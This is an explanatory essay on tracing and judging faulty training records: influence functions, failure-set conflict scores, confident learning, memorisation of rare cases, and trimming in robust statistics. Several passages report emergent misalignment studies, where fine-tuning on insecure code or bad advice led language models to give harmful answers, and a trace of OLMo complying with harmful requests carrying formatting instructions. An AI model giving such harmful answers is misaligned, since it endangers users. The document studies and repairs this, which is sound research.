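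OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting the remaining images. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that was half cats and half dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. To avoid listing every affected category by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. An image with an estimated 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

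This classifier had to be fairly weak so that it would pick up broad categories the filter had thinned out. If it had learned the filter's exact rule, it would have assigned the same weight to every surviving image, and the weighting would have corrected nothing.

After reweighting, "woman" was down 1% and "man" was up 1%, a ratio of about 0.98. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had already found. The reweighting was meant only to undo the filter's effect, so any imbalance in the original data remained. OpenAI acknowledges that the word counts are only a proxy, and they can't show whether the remaining pictures of women are as varied as the full set was.

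*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found similar side effects. Filtering out images of children also left fewer images of related subjects, such as mothers and playgrounds. When prompted with "mother" or "woman", models trained on a filtered dataset of faces produced more stylised pictures, such as paintings, which suggests they had more trouble producing photorealistic ones.

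The closest recent match to OpenAI's word counts is a study of text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of real, named people each one removed. A list of banned words, mostly matching sexual terms, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically make women more underrepresented. That list did so, but only slightly, because both removal rates were small. The retention ratio is 0.958/0.977, or 0.98, about the same as for DALL·E 2's data after the correction.

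A quality filter had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. It favoured pages that resembled those linked from popular Reddit posts, and it removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Mentions of Western women were therefore 1.21 times as likely to be kept.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured datasets and trained no models on them, so it is still unknown how these ratios affect a model's answers. A filter can also remove almost all of one group while the average stays near 1. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered pages.

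## Finding the records behind a failure and judging whether they are wrong

OpenAI's image filters picked out records by their content. A developer whose model has just failed a test usually has to work back from the bad output to the records that produced it. The developer first traces which records pushed the model towards the failure, then judges whether those records are wrong. Tracing takes less compute than it used to and is fairly reliable for some behaviours. Even a strong trace doesn't prove that a record is wrong, because true records can also cause failures.

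### Estimating the effect of one record

The direct way to measure a record's effect is to delete it, retrain, and compare the two models. Doing this for every record takes as many retrainings as there are records. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It calculates how the trained model would shift if one record counted for slightly more, then scales the answer to estimate what deletion would do. Their formula for the effect of a training record z on a test case is

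influence(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction. In maximum likelihood it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the training record, lists how much that loss would change if each weight in the model moved a little. It is close to zero for a record that the model already fits well.
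- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks a push that many other records resist and magnifies one that few resist.
- ∇L(test) lists how the loss on the test case responds to the same movements of the weights.

The minus sign is there because training moves the model's weights to lower the loss. Deleting a record from a set of n changes that record's weight in the training loss by −1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n gives the estimated effect of deletion.

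The log from the two weather stations is small enough to check this by hand. Its model has one weight, the success probability f = 50/200 = 0.25, and we can measure influence on the expected number of attempts, 1/f = 4, instead of on the test loss. For a failed message the loss is −ln(1 − f), with gradient 1/(1 − f) = 4/3. The Hessian is 1/(f(1 − f)) = 16/3, and the slope of 1/f is −1/f² = −16. The influence is therefore 16 × 3/16 × 4/3 = 4, and deleting the message should change the expected number of attempts by −4/200 = −0.02. Retraining without it gives 199/50 = 3.98, a drop of exactly 0.02.

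All 150 failures get the same score, so the score can't be used to separate real losses from logging errors. A developer could even use the calculation to find the few records whose removal flips a test result, whether or not those records are true.

In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects closely matched the effects of actual retraining. They also point out that a record has more influence if its loss is high, and also if it pulls the weights in a direction that the other data do little to constrain. A mislabelled record often has both properties, but so does a correct record of something rare. In one of their examples, a training image of a 7 made the model less confident about another 7 because it treated the two images as very different.

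The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, which rarely happens with large networks. Their Hessians are too big to invert, so researchers use approximations, the best known of which is EK-FAC. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting scores point to the right records. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that carried a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For each query that only the model trained on all the sentences answered correctly, they looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences.

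For one pattern ("there are few cars", as opposed to "there are all cars"), up to 86% of those sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, and only 26% did in models trained on Wikipedia. With one of the approximations, two-thirds of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned just one of the two, such as Paris without France. Such sentences are loosely relevant, but a developer who deleted them to remove a false claim would mostly delete sentences that never made that claim. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misplaced blame could lead people to remove data wrongly.

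### Flagging whatever conflicts with the failures

Tanno and colleagues' method, which erases the records most responsible for a set of failures, starts from a batch of mistakes instead of a single test case. Tanno and colleagues first collect the test cases that the model got wrong, the failure set. They then train the model a little further on those cases with the right answers, while a penalty keeps its weights close to their old values. Finally they compare how probable each training record looks before and after:

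r(z) = log p(z | old weights) − log p(z | weights after learning the failure set)

If r(z) is positive, learning the right answers has made the record harder to explain, so the record conflicts with the failure set. The method flags records with positive scores and erases their effect. An ordinary influence score is a special case in which the extra training is a single step.

The method assumes that harmful training records are the main reason for the failures, as Tanno and colleagues state openly. The radio link shows what can happen when this is false. Suppose the engineers send 200 new messages and 50 arrive. The model gives every message a 25% chance of arriving, so its best guess is always "lost", and it is wrong about the 50 that arrived, which become the failure set. Learning from them raises the predicted probability of arrival to 100/250 = 0.4. Each lost message in the training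 log then scores ln 0.75 − ln 0.6 = +0.22, and each arrival scores ln 0.25 − ln 0.4 = −0.47.

The method flags all 150 failures, even though every entry in the log and in the engineers' test records is accurate and the model's 25% is correct. The problem is that a list of the model's mistakes leaves out the 150 new messages it correctly predicted would fail.

Tanno and colleagues also measure accuracy on the test cases that the original model got right. This check would catch this crude case, because a model trained without any failures would get all 150 of those test cases wrong. The check is weaker if the whole test is narrow or mistaken. If the engineers ran the test only in July, correct records of January ice storms would conflict with it, and there would be no winter test cases to show the damage from deleting them. If the receiver wrote "delivered" for messages that never arrived,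 correct records of lost messages would conflict with the false records in the test. A positive score means that two sets of data disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong or whether they describe different conditions.

When Tanno and colleagues flipped labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7, their score found the flipped records sooner than rival methods did. In another test, they added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes, about 12% of the training data. The method selected few of the corrupted images. Many of its top picks were ambiguous images from other classes, such as misshapen digits and close-up views of vehicles, and one was a real labelling error. Deleting the top picks fixed more of the failures than deleting every corrupted image did.

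The method achieved its aim of fixing failures, but it would have failed as a search for damaged records, because the damaged records did little harm and many of the intact ones did more. On the digits, the top 1,000 picks were also a third of the 3,000 training images.

### Causing bad behaviour and being wrong

Language models allow a stronger test because researchers can mix good and bad training records in known proportions. Most of this work uses emergent misalignment, in which a model given extra training on one narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

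In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) built four training sets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves held objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics solutions with mistakes. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on these sets, scored every record for its influence, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Another language model then rated the models' answers for traits such as "evil". Removing the top-scoring records cut the rating substantially in every setting, while training on only those records raised it. With the insecure code, the evil score was about 1% after training on the full set and about 10% after training on only the top-scoring records.

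They also compared several ways of scoring records. An ordinary influence function estimates which records made a particular answer more likely, but it can respond to the wrong feature of that answer. For a test answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and freedom-of-speech laws, the ordinary scores pointed to records about legal terms and tax relief. Concept influence replaces the answer with a direction inside the network, a pattern of activity that tracks the trait itself. It beat ordinary influence functions on all four sets. The vector filter, the alternative that needs the least computation, skips the gradients and measures how strongly each record activates that direction.

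| Method | Time to score 1,000 records |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference (also compares each record with the model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | 1,170 seconds |

The two slow methods take even longer than this, because the figures exclude the time needed to invert the Hessian. The fast methods worked well when the bad records resembled the bad behaviour. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful records, presumably because incorrect arithmetic does not resemble malicious text.

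Kowal and colleagues then tried real data, a public collection of conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The filter therefore works well on this benchmark. But since only about 2–3% of the conversations were toxic, nearly all of the 95% left out had nothing obviously wrong with them, and a test of instruction-following doesn't measure what else the model might have learned from them.

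Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) separated a record's influence from its wrongness more sharply by using training sets in which every record was bad, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. The main set held 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of the test questions. They tried several ways of choosing a fifth of the records to delete, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

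| Records deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

In the last row, all the deleted records contained bad advice, and deleting them made the model worse. A model trained only on these low-influence records still became misaligned, but their effect was weaker than that of the records that remained.

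Paulo and colleagues compared these results with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a response is. Deleting the records it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. In a second experiment, they mixed good and bad advice half and half. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for EK-FAC influence scores. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad record scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.) Paulo and colleagues report that EK-FAC was still the better guide to which records to delete, but by a smaller margin than before, because deleting records by WildGuard rating now changed the misalignment rate about as much.

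Influence is also hard to read as a measure of error because scores for the same records differed from model to model. For car advice, the rank correlations between models mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. So a piece of career advice can be among the most damaging records for one model and among the mildest for another, even though the advice is equally bad in both cases. When a language model rated how wrong the records were, its ratings were only moderately related to influence.

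Influence scores may not always choose better deletions than a judge of content. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 records of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and had each method choose 6,000 to delete.

| Method | Share of deleted records that were bad | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
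| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation-based | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Here the judge of content performed best by a wide margin, and EK-FAC barely beat chance. One likely reason this differs from Paulo and colleagues' result is the size of the deletion. A developer who can delete as many records as there are bad ones only has to recognise them, but the records' relative influence matters when the developer deletes fewer and has to choose among them. Even in this table, the activation-based method caught fewer bad records than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so catching more bad records did not always reduce misalignment more.

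Attribution methods often disagree with one another, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies have found influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting the records. Retraining is the obvious check, but it took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar. Retraining also confirms only that the records caused the behaviour, not that they are wrong.

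### A trace that led to suspect labels

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the bad records themselves. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused many harmful requests after its first round of fine-tuning, but after the next round it complied with some of them, only when they included a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit.

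That second round used 378,000 preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked "accepted" and the other "rejected", and training moves the model towards the accepted one. Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the two versions of the model behaved differently and averaged the difference in the network's internal activity to get a probe. They ranked every pair by how closely the difference between its two responses pointed in the same direction as the probe.

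Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Scores for mathematics, following instructions and not refusing harmless requests did not fall. The probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged every pair. But both expensive methods did better than the probe at the smallest deletion size.

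This trace also found pairs that a person could judge. In the top-ranked ones, the accepted response complied with an explicit or degrading request and the rejected one declined, which looks like a labelling mistake. Swapping the two labels instead of deleting the pairs cut the behaviour by 78% and slightly reduced mathematics performance. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the data contain systematically mislabelled pairs.

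The labels may well be wrong, but the swap is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Each swapped pair trains the model to refuse where the original trained it to comply, so swapping would reduce compliance even if every original label had been deliberate. One of the top five pairs concerns a poem that mocks a public figure's looks, and a labelling policy could reasonably allow that. Checking the labels against the policy that the labellers were supposed to follow would settle the matter. The records' origin was another useful lead. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out the four that contributed most to the problem reduced it by 84%, more than either of the other repairs. An investigator could also examine four sources much more easily than 30,000 pairs.

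Some behaviours don't come from a small set of records. Besides their test with financial advice, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that a newer OLMo model picks up in fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 records with several methods and deleted the top 10%, then the top 25%. For nearly every habit, this worked no better than deleting records at random. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the records contained wording like "your feelings are valid", so even the 10% deletion was large enough to remove them all.

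Most of the habits also appeared in a model that Rosser and Lee fine-tuned only on coding problems. Their best guess is that earlier training had already taught the model assistant-like habits, which almost any fine-tuning then brings out. They used a small-scale version of the training, so the result may not fully carry over to the real one. The finding still complicates repairing models by deletion, because an attribution method returns a ranked list of records even if none of those records caused the failure.

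### Looking for wrong labels

Methods for judging records usually flag labels that seem out of place, without using the failure itself. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed for data sorted into classes (*Confident Learning*, 2019). It needs only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities. The model must not have been trained on the record being judged, because a network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it with confidence.

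The method first sets a threshold for every class j:

tⱼ = the average probability that the model gives to class j, over all records labelled j

A record labelled i then counts as a likely j if the model gives j a probability of at least tⱼ. If several classes pass their thresholds, the record is counted as the most probable one. Suppose the average probability, which sets the threshold, is 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs. If the model gives a picture labelled "cat" a 75% chance of being a dog, the label is a suspected error, because 0.75 is above 0.7. A 75% chance of being a cat would not be enough to flag a picture labelled "dog", because the threshold for cats is 0.9. The separate thresholds allow for a model that tends to give higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

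The method uses these counts to estimate how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, then removes the suspected errors before the final training. Northcutt and colleagues proved that it finds the errors exactly under certain conditions, and cleaning the large image collection ImageNet this way moderately improved a model's accuracy.

The central assumption is that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, not on the particular record. This assumption is often reasonable, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. It is less reasonable for safety data, where mistakes tend to cluster in difficult conditions. A sensor may fail mainly in heavy rain, and annotators make more mistakes on blurred pictures.

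The method also assumes that every record has one true label. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles carried the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the label is true, and the fault is that the list of classes contains both. The method detects disagreements between a model and a label, and these need not match what people regard as errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on a standard set of small photographs and found that they did not match well.

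### Rare cases look like mistakes

Northcutt and colleagues call the probability that a model assigns to a record's own label its self-confidence. They treat low self-confidence, which is equivalent to high loss, as a rough sign of a labelling error. But a model also assigns a low probability to a correct label if its training data contained few similar records. Suppose a driving dataset contains one picture of a person in a wheelchair, correctly labelled "pedestrian". A model trained without any similar pictures may assign a high probability to "bicycle", and their method, confident learning, would then flag the correct label.

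Vitaly Feldman proposed a theory of why this confusion is hard to avoid. Real data often have a long tail, meaning that rare and atypical cases together make up a large share of the whole, so many kinds of case appear only once in the training set. A learning algorithm can't distinguish an odd record that is a mistake from one that is the only example of a real kind. If it ignores every such record, it fails on all the rare kinds. To get close to the best possible accuracy, it has to memorise the odd records, including the mistakes.

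Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory. They define how far a model memorises record i as

mem(i) = P(model is right about i, if trained with i) − P(model is right about i, if trained without i)

A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because the model can learn to identify it from other pictures of bees. A picture that the model gets right only after training on it scores near 1. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, so the researchers trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data. For each record, they compared the models trained on it with the models trained without it.

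On ImageNet, about 32% of the records scored 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang looked through the high-scoring records and found a mixture of atypical examples, outliers and labelling mistakes. Deleting these records lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for deleting the same number at random. If most of them had been mistakes, deleting them should have had little effect on accuracy or improved it.

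The overall loss of 3.4 points from deleting a third of the data doesn't show where the loss falls. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang identified the memorised records that clearly helped with at least one test picture. Deleting them lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test pictures that these records had helped, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily accept such a deletion. On ImageNet, 1,298 test pictures depended strongly on a single training record.

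The CIFAR-100 numbers probably overstate the damage from deleting records in practice. The dataset contains many near-duplicates, and the strongest links were often between a training photograph and a test photograph of the same scene. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, and these mostly connected pictures that looked alike but came from different sets of photographs. Feldman and Zhang expect the damage to be greater for under-represented groups, since fewer other records can replace the deleted ones.

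Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced dataset cartography in 2020 as a way to pick out suspect records. It tracks the probability that the model gives to each record's label after every pass through the training data. If the probability stays low throughout, the record is "hard to learn", and many labelling errors fall into this group. If it swings up and down, the record is "ambiguous", and such records were especially useful for performance on new kinds of data. Tracking these changes is a better way to decide which records to read first than using a single loss figure. But a correct record with no similar records in the data can also stay hard to learn throughout training.

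A more promising check is whether the suspect record helps the model with any *other* case. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, says that useless or mislabelled records can't be told apart from useful rare ones by how each record affects the model's prediction for that same record. They differ in their effect on test cases, because a correctly labelled picture of a wheelchair user helps the model with other pictures of wheelchair users and a mislabelled one does not. This check works only if the test set contains another example of the rare kind. Otherwise the rare record looks useless, and the test set can't reveal the harm of deleting it either.

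Later work has found that rare records can also affect how a model performs on other kinds of records. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) made the digit 9 rare in a training set of 40,000 examples and trained 100 models on random 80% subsets. Including an example with a 9 lowered the loss on that example by 2.41 on average, and by as much as 80 in one case. The paper concludes that a single rare example can strongly affect how well a model handles combinations unlike those in its training data.

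A detector that flags records with high loss can flag more genuine records than errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 braking records are wrong, and another 300 are correct but describe rare conditions. If the detector flags 90% of each group and nothing else, it returns 90 errors and 270 genuine records, so only a quarter of the flagged records are wrong. Deleting them all removes 90% of the errors, but also 90% of the correct records of rare conditions that the model could have learned from. A stricter threshold would shorten the list, but it would raise the proportion of errors only if errors had higher losses than rare cases, and often they don't.

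### What settles a single case

Four kinds of evidence from outside the dataset and the model can help to settle whether a flagged record is wrong.

The first step is to compare the record with its source, which takes about a minute. A sentence that seems absurd in a training file may have lost a "not" when software extracted it from a web page. If the original page contains the same sentence, the record is a faithful copy, and the next step is to check whether the claim is true. A low probability from a model is poor evidence that the claim is false, particularly if the claim is rare in the training data.

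An instrument's own log can settle whether a measurement is wrong. A crash report, a failed calibration or a low-battery warning is an assignable cause if it covers the moment of the suspect reading. It is strong evidence because it was recorded independently of the test that the model later failed. For the same reason, the investigator must apply it to every reading it covers. If a brake sensor was faulty from two until four in the afternoon, the short stops from those two hours are as doubtful as the long ones. Deleting only the long ones would bias the estimate, as it did with the worn sensor.

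Re-measurement works well for things that don't change between measurements, so an engineer can weigh the same part again or send another message over the same link. A past event such as last winter's ice storm can't be re-measured. Re-measurement also works less well for chance events. If a car overshoots on 10% of its wet-road stops, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five repeats of a disputed stop will all end without an overshoot, so five such results are only weak evidence against the original record. It takes 29 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one overshoot.

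When the record is a human judgement, a second labeller can check it. The second labeller should not see the first label, the model's prediction or the safety test result, because any of these could sway the answer. If two equally reliable labellers disagree on a yes-or-no question, their answers give no reason to prefer either label, so a third labeller or an expert has to decide. If several careful people keep disagreeing, the record is probably ambiguous, and recording how the votes split is more accurate than choosing one label. Labellers can also all make the same mistake, for example if none of them has ever seen the rare disease in an X-ray.

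Checks like these take minutes or hours per record, so checking all 30,000 records on a list may be impractical. A random sample can estimate how many are wrong. If investigators check 200 of the 30,000 flagged records and find 150 wrong, the error rate is about 75%, plus or minus 6 points, and deleting the whole list would destroy roughly 7,500 sound records. They should also check a random sample of unflagged records. If the error rate there is similar, the flags don't help identify wrong records. This second sample can also reveal false records that helped the model pass.

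## What robust statistics allows one to trim

Statisticians have long used trimming to handle bad data without the slow work of checking every suspect record against its source. They discard a fixed share of the most extreme values and accept that some of those values were correct. Trimming is the simplest tool of robust statistics, the study of estimates that a small share of bad records cannot ruin. The theory limits how much they can discard and how wrong the result can be, provided certain assumptions about the good records hold.

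### Ten stops

A test car makes ten stops from the same speed, and a technician types in the distances in metres:

38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 41, 42, 43, 44, 72

The mean is 44.0, although only one stop was longer than that. A trimmed mean sorts the values from x₁ to xₙ, drops k of them at each end and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

With k = 1, the 38 and the 72 go, and the result is 330/8 = 41.25.

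Suppose the 72 is a typing error for 42. The correct mean is then 41.0, so the trimmed mean is off by a quarter of a metre and the ordinary mean by three metres. Trimming reduced the error without anyone having to find out which value was wrong. It also discarded the 38, which was correct, but that did little harm.

Now suppose the car hit a patch of ice. The 72-metre reading is correct, 44.0 is the true average of the ten stops, and the trimmed mean is 2.75 metres too low. The error is worse if the specification limits long stops, for example by allowing at most 5% of stops to exceed 60 metres. The full log gives an estimate of 10%, so the car fails. After trimming, none of the eight remaining stops exceeds 60 metres, so the estimate falls to zero and the car passes.

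Ten stops are too few to settle a limit of 5% anyway. It would take 59 stops without a single long one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. But a longer log would not fix the problem with trimming. If a share p of all stops exceed 60 metres, and someone trims a share α at each end, the estimated rate becomes

(p − α) / (1 − 2α), or zero if p is no larger than α

When the true rate p is 10%, trimming 5.6% of the data at each end is enough for the car to pass. Trimming 10% at each end gives an estimate of zero whether p is 10% or 0.1%. Trimming protects an estimate of the centre by ignoring the tails, but many safety specifications are about one of the tails.

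### What a share of bad records can do

Any guarantee for trimming needs a description of how the data went wrong. The standard one is Huber's contamination model, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, write as

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

Here X is the distribution of the good records, N can be any distribution, and ε is the share of records that come from N. In a stronger version, an adversary looks through n good records and replaces up to εn of them with anything. That version covers harmful deletions as well as false entries, since the adversary can choose which good records to remove.

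The crudest measure of an estimator's resistance is its breakdown point. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, defines it for a sample of n records as

ε* = the smallest m/n for which replacing m records can move the estimate arbitrarily far

The breakdown point of the mean is 1/n. If the technician had typed 7,200 instead of 72, the mean of the ten stops would have been 756.8 metres, while the trimmed mean would still have been 41.25. Dropping k values at each end protects against k bad ones, so the trimmed mean has a breakdown point of (k + 1)/n, or 20% here. The median's is about 50%. Rousseeuw explains that no method can do better, because with more contamination it becomes impossible to tell the good part of the sample from the bad.

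For the sensor network in the Data Repair paper, the repair removed about 60% of the forwarding records. If those records were errors, then errors outnumbered good records, and no robust estimator could have separated the two without evidence from outside the log.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays within some bounds, which may be wide. Rousseeuw treats it as necessary but not sufficient for a good method. Tighter guarantees depend on the spread of the good data. Deleting a share ε of a set of numbers with standard deviation σ can move their mean by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). The ten stops have a standard deviation of 9.5 metres, so deleting one could move their mean by up to 3.2 metres. Deleting the 72-metre stop moves it by 3.1 metres, which is close to that limit.

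Diakonikolas and Kane bound the error of the trimmed mean when a fraction ε of the data is contaminated. If the good data are known only to have a standard deviation of at most σ, the error is of order σ√ε. If their tails are as thin as those of a bell curve, the error falls to order σε√log(1/ε). With 1% contamination, these errors are roughly 0.1σ and 0.02σ, up to constant factors. No estimator can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

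Unlike ordinary sampling error, this error doesn't vanish as the log grows. In their proof for bell curves, Diakonikolas and Kane construct two different true distributions, each with its own kind of noise, that produce identical data. The same limit applies to the stopping distances. If a tenth of a million logged stops lie near 72 metres, no one can tell from the numbers alone whether those entries are typing errors or stops on ice.

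### The price of trimming

Trimming loses information even when no record is wrong. Statisticians measure this loss through an estimator's efficiency. An estimator with 70% efficiency is as precise as the best one would be with 70% of the records. On data that follow a bell curve exactly, the mean is the best estimator and the median has an efficiency of about 64%.

A light trim loses much less than that, and on slightly messy data it is better than not trimming. *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the field, considers bell-curve data in which up to a tenth of the values have three times the usual spread. When a tenth of the values are like this, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95% over the whole range. The wide values could be careful measurements from a noisier instrument rather than errors, and trimming them would still give a better estimate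 of the centre.

But in that example, wide values fall equally often on both sides. When the good data are skewed, the trimmed mean converges to a value other than the true mean. Suppose messages on a radio link wait ten seconds on average, and the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few very long ones. If an engineer drops a tenth of the waits at each end, the average of the rest is about 8.3 seconds, even with a billion messages. Actuaries face the same problem when they drop the highest and lowest past losses before averaging, because a few huge claims make up much of the total.

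One-sided contamination also causes bias. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, therefore extended Huber's approach to contamination that may be asymmetric and looked for estimators with low variance and low bias. In a large training set the bias matters more, because extra records reduce the variance but not the bias.

*Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?* (Stigler, 1977) compared eleven estimators on twenty historical data sets, using modern values as stand-ins for the true ones. The data were measurements of the sun's parallax from 1761, the density of the earth from 1798 and the speed of light from around 1880. Light trimming did somewhat better than the plain mean, but the mean compared well with many of the newer robust estimators.

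These were attempts to measure a constant, the task trimming suits best, and even there the gain was modest. One likely reason is that the instruments of the time had errors that affected whole series of readings. If a clock runs slow, every value shifts, and removing the highest and lowest values doesn't correct the shift. Nor would trimming help a car maker whose brake sensor always reads two metres short.

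### Trimming a fitted model

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome from a situation, so a record is extreme only in relation to a prediction. Ordinary least squares fits a line by minimising the sum of the squared residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the line. Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares adds up only the h smallest:

minimise r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

where r²₍₁₎ is the smallest squared residual, r²₍₂₎ the next, and so on. The choice of line affects which records count, and the method searches for the combination with the smallest total. For the ten stops, where the "line" is a single number, h = 9 leaves out the 72 and gives 40.9. Unlike the trimmed mean, it doesn't have to drop a short stop as well.

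When the fit uses only a little over half of the records (h slightly above n/2), its breakdown point is close to 50%. But on clean, normally distributed data, its efficiency is about 7% by Rousseeuw's formula, so 1,000 records give about as much precision as 70 would with a fully efficient method. Rousseeuw recommends using a robust fit to find the outlying records and then running a more efficient method that gives them little or no weight.

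Fitting a line by least squares and then deleting the points furthest from it can remove good data. In an example of Rousseeuw's, thirty good points lie close to the line y = x + 2, and twenty bad ones form a cluster away from it. Least squares fits one line to both groups, and its slope is −0.47 instead of 1. The largest residuals then belong to good points, so a developer who deleted the worst-fitting records would start with true ones. Least median of squares, a close relative of least trimmed squares that minimises the median squared residual, gives a slope of 0.97.

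A robust fit can find bad records that an ordinary fit hides. But it identifies a minority that departs from the majority's pattern, and that minority may be genuine. A standard teaching example plots the brightness of 47 stars in one cluster against their temperature. Most lie in a band where hotter stars are brighter. Four red supergiants, which are cool but very bright, pull the least-squares line so far that it slopes the wrong way, and a robust fit sets them aside. That is right if the goal is to describe the band, but it removes the evidence of how bright a cool star can be.

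Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, apply the same idea to models in general, including neural networks. Their estimator replaces squared residuals with the training loss:

minimise, over weights θ and sets S of αn records, the sum of loss(θ, record) over S

Here α is the share of records to keep. Searching every possible set is infeasible, so they alternate between two steps:

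1. Using the current model, pick the αn records with the lowest loss.
2. Train on those records, then go back to step 1 and choose again from the full data.

A record dropped in one round can therefore return in a later one, unlike a deleted record. The method relies on a pattern seen in several experiments with corrupted data, where networks early in training were more accurate on clean records than on bad ones.

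For linear models with errors only in the outcomes, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, until noise in the clean records limits further progress. The proof requires α to be smaller than the true share of clean records, so a developer who wants this guarantee must know a lower bound on that share.

Another of their theorems covers the case where the minority records are correct. Suppose the records come from several groups, each with its own linear rule. If α is smaller than one group's share, and training starts close enough to that group's rule, the method converges towards that rule. The formal setup counts all the other groups' records as bad. If nine-tenths of a log came from dry roads and a tenth from ice, keeping 85% of the records would tend to produce a model of dry roads and discard all the ice records, even though every record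 in the log was correct.

### Filtering in many dimensions

In large models, a record can have thousands of features and be harmful without being extreme. Suppose each record has 10,000 features that vary independently around their means with a standard deviation of 1. A typical good record then lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the overall mean. Suppose also that 1% of the records are bad, and that they too lie 100 units away but all in the same direction. No bad record is unusually distant, yet together they move the mean by one unit. A rule that removed the bad records by distance would have to remove most of the good ones too.

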